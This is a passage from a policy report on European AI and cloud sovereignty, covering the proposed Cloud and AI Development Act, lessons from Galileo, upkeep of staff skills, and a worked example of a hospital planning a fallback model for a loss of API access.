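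The European Commission proposed a larger program on June 3, 2026, nine days before the Fable 5 directive. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains its main law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. The law aims to at least triple Europe's data center capacity by 2035 and would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels:

- **Level 1** sets basic requirements that the big American cloud companies would meet.
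- **Level 2** could admit clouds that run on American technology but have a European majority owner.
- **Level 3** would exclude American companies unless the Commission made an exception.
- **Level 4** requires full European control and would cover about 1 percent of public-sector data.

To avoid American retaliation, the Commission left out an explicit preference for European suppliers, and member states would enforce the levels themselves. Blancato expects American companies could win contracts in the more lenient countries. They could also benefit from the faster building permits, because they are already spending heavily on European data centers. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats reliance on foreign clouds as a matter of information security. That focus is a serious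 weakness, because a cloud can keep data secret and still fail when its American supplier has to stop sending software updates.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the law was still a proposal in mid-November, and most objections came from critics outside the EU who consider it discriminatory. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the funding figures in the wider package, such as €200 billion for data centers, are mostly targets for what the Commission hopes to mobilize. The target for open-source software is €2 billion over seven years.

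American companies already sell "sovereign" clouds. Amazon's European version has its own infrastructure and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues think it offers narrower legal protection than clouds with a European majority owner. They also report doubts about how isolated the supposedly disconnected clouds are.

### Guaranteed access and Galileo

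A supply treaty for AI would have to bind both the provider and the government that can overrule it. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to seek published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Dependent countries would have to make concessions to get such terms. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for its AI partnership with the United States.

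Governments' experience with GPS suggests that a supplier's promise may be worth little. When the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, it said it did not intend to do so again. Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo, anyway, although Paul Wolfowitz, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, wrote to NATO defense ministers in December 2001 to object. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make the systems compatible. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, having cost more than €10 billion. By then Russia had revived its own system, and China was building one.

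Phones now use several of these systems together, so Galileo became a second source rather than a replacement. When it failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers kept using GPS. But Europe needed about fifteen years to reach that point, and Woodward and Rogoyski think AI promises are even less credible, because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors. Recent American policy supports their doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule giving eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and model weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it four months later.

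Negotiated access is therefore a weak first defense. It should work best for a country that can retaliate, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines, or one with a fallback good enough that cutting it off would achieve little.

Skeptics reply that countries hardly need guarantees, because software always gets past controls. American limits on exporting strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000, once programmers everywhere could copy the code. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls fail slowly, and that a country shut out for months or years would suffer. Their answer is strong for cyber defense, but for most office work, an open-weight model some months behind the frontier would limit the harm.

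### People who can work without the model

Airlines already pay to maintain flying skills that automation makes mostly unnecessary. Pilots train regularly in simulators, and in January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged US airlines to have them fly by hand more often. An office can maintain its staff's skills by having them do a fixed share of the work without AI. This takes extra time, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

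This kind of practice maintains a skill only in people who have already learned it. Beginners need much more unaided work, or a tutor that withholds the answer, before occasional drills help them. Voluntary practice will probably fail, since many of the experienced programmers METR studied held back tasks rather than do them without AI.

### A hospital loses its model for three weeks

Suppose a 500-bed European hospital uses an American model through an API for four jobs, and its managers want to survive a loss about as long as the Fable 5 withdrawal. The volumes, times and prices below are assumptions. The managers begin with how long each job can wait:

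| Job | Items a day | Longest delay | Plan for the three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting referral letters by urgency | 400 | One day | Fallback model, with a nurse checking each letter |
| Drafting discharge letters | 100 | A few hours | Fallback model, with doctors writing the difficult ones |
| Translating appointment letters | 50 | Three days | Ordinary translation software |
| Assigning billing codes | 100 | A month | Let the work wait |

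Only the first two jobs need a fallback. A nurse takes four minutes to sort a letter by hand and one minute to check the model's answer, so losing the model adds 20 hours of nursing a day. A doctor takes 20 minutes to write a discharge letter and 8 to correct a draft, which adds 20 hours of doctors' time a day. At $60 an hour, the extra work would cost $2,400 a day, or about $50,000 over three weeks.

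A small server with two processors might cost $100,000. On cost alone, the hospital should work by hand unless it expects to lose access for more than about 42 days in total. But the hospital buys the server, because it probably cannot find 40 spare hours of nurses' and doctors' time every day, and a cutoff could last much longer than three weeks, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic did.

The hospital can use a smaller server than Kimi K3 would require. The two jobs involve reading about 3.2 million tokens and writing 200,000 a day, or about 110 and 7 a second over eight hours. One of the server's two processors can handle that with a model the size of Verint's Qwen3-32B, even at busy times, and the other is a spare. The hospital stores the weights on its own disks and keeps the server on its own network, so the fallback still works if the hospital loses a cloud account.

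The test has to check for the worst error, a missed urgent case. The managers collect 300 old letters that doctors judged urgent and require the fallback to flag all of them. A model that misses one urgent letter in a hundred would pass only about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. They also test the fallback on several hundred routine letters, since a model that called everything urgent would pass the first test. Staff repeat both tests whenever either model changes.

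The hospital also signs a contract with a second provider and completes the privacy approval in advance. If the first provider fails, the software switches to the second the same evening, and if both fail, the local server takes over. Once a quarter, technicians block the outside models for a working day. The drill shows whether the switch works and whether other products, such as the appointment system, rely on the same provider.

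Finally, nurses sort 20 letters a day by hand before they see the model's answer. This takes an extra hour a day in total, keeps them in practice and lets the hospital check the main model daily. If the provider has not restored access after three weeks, the hospital can use its existing tests to choose a permanent replacement while running on the fallback.
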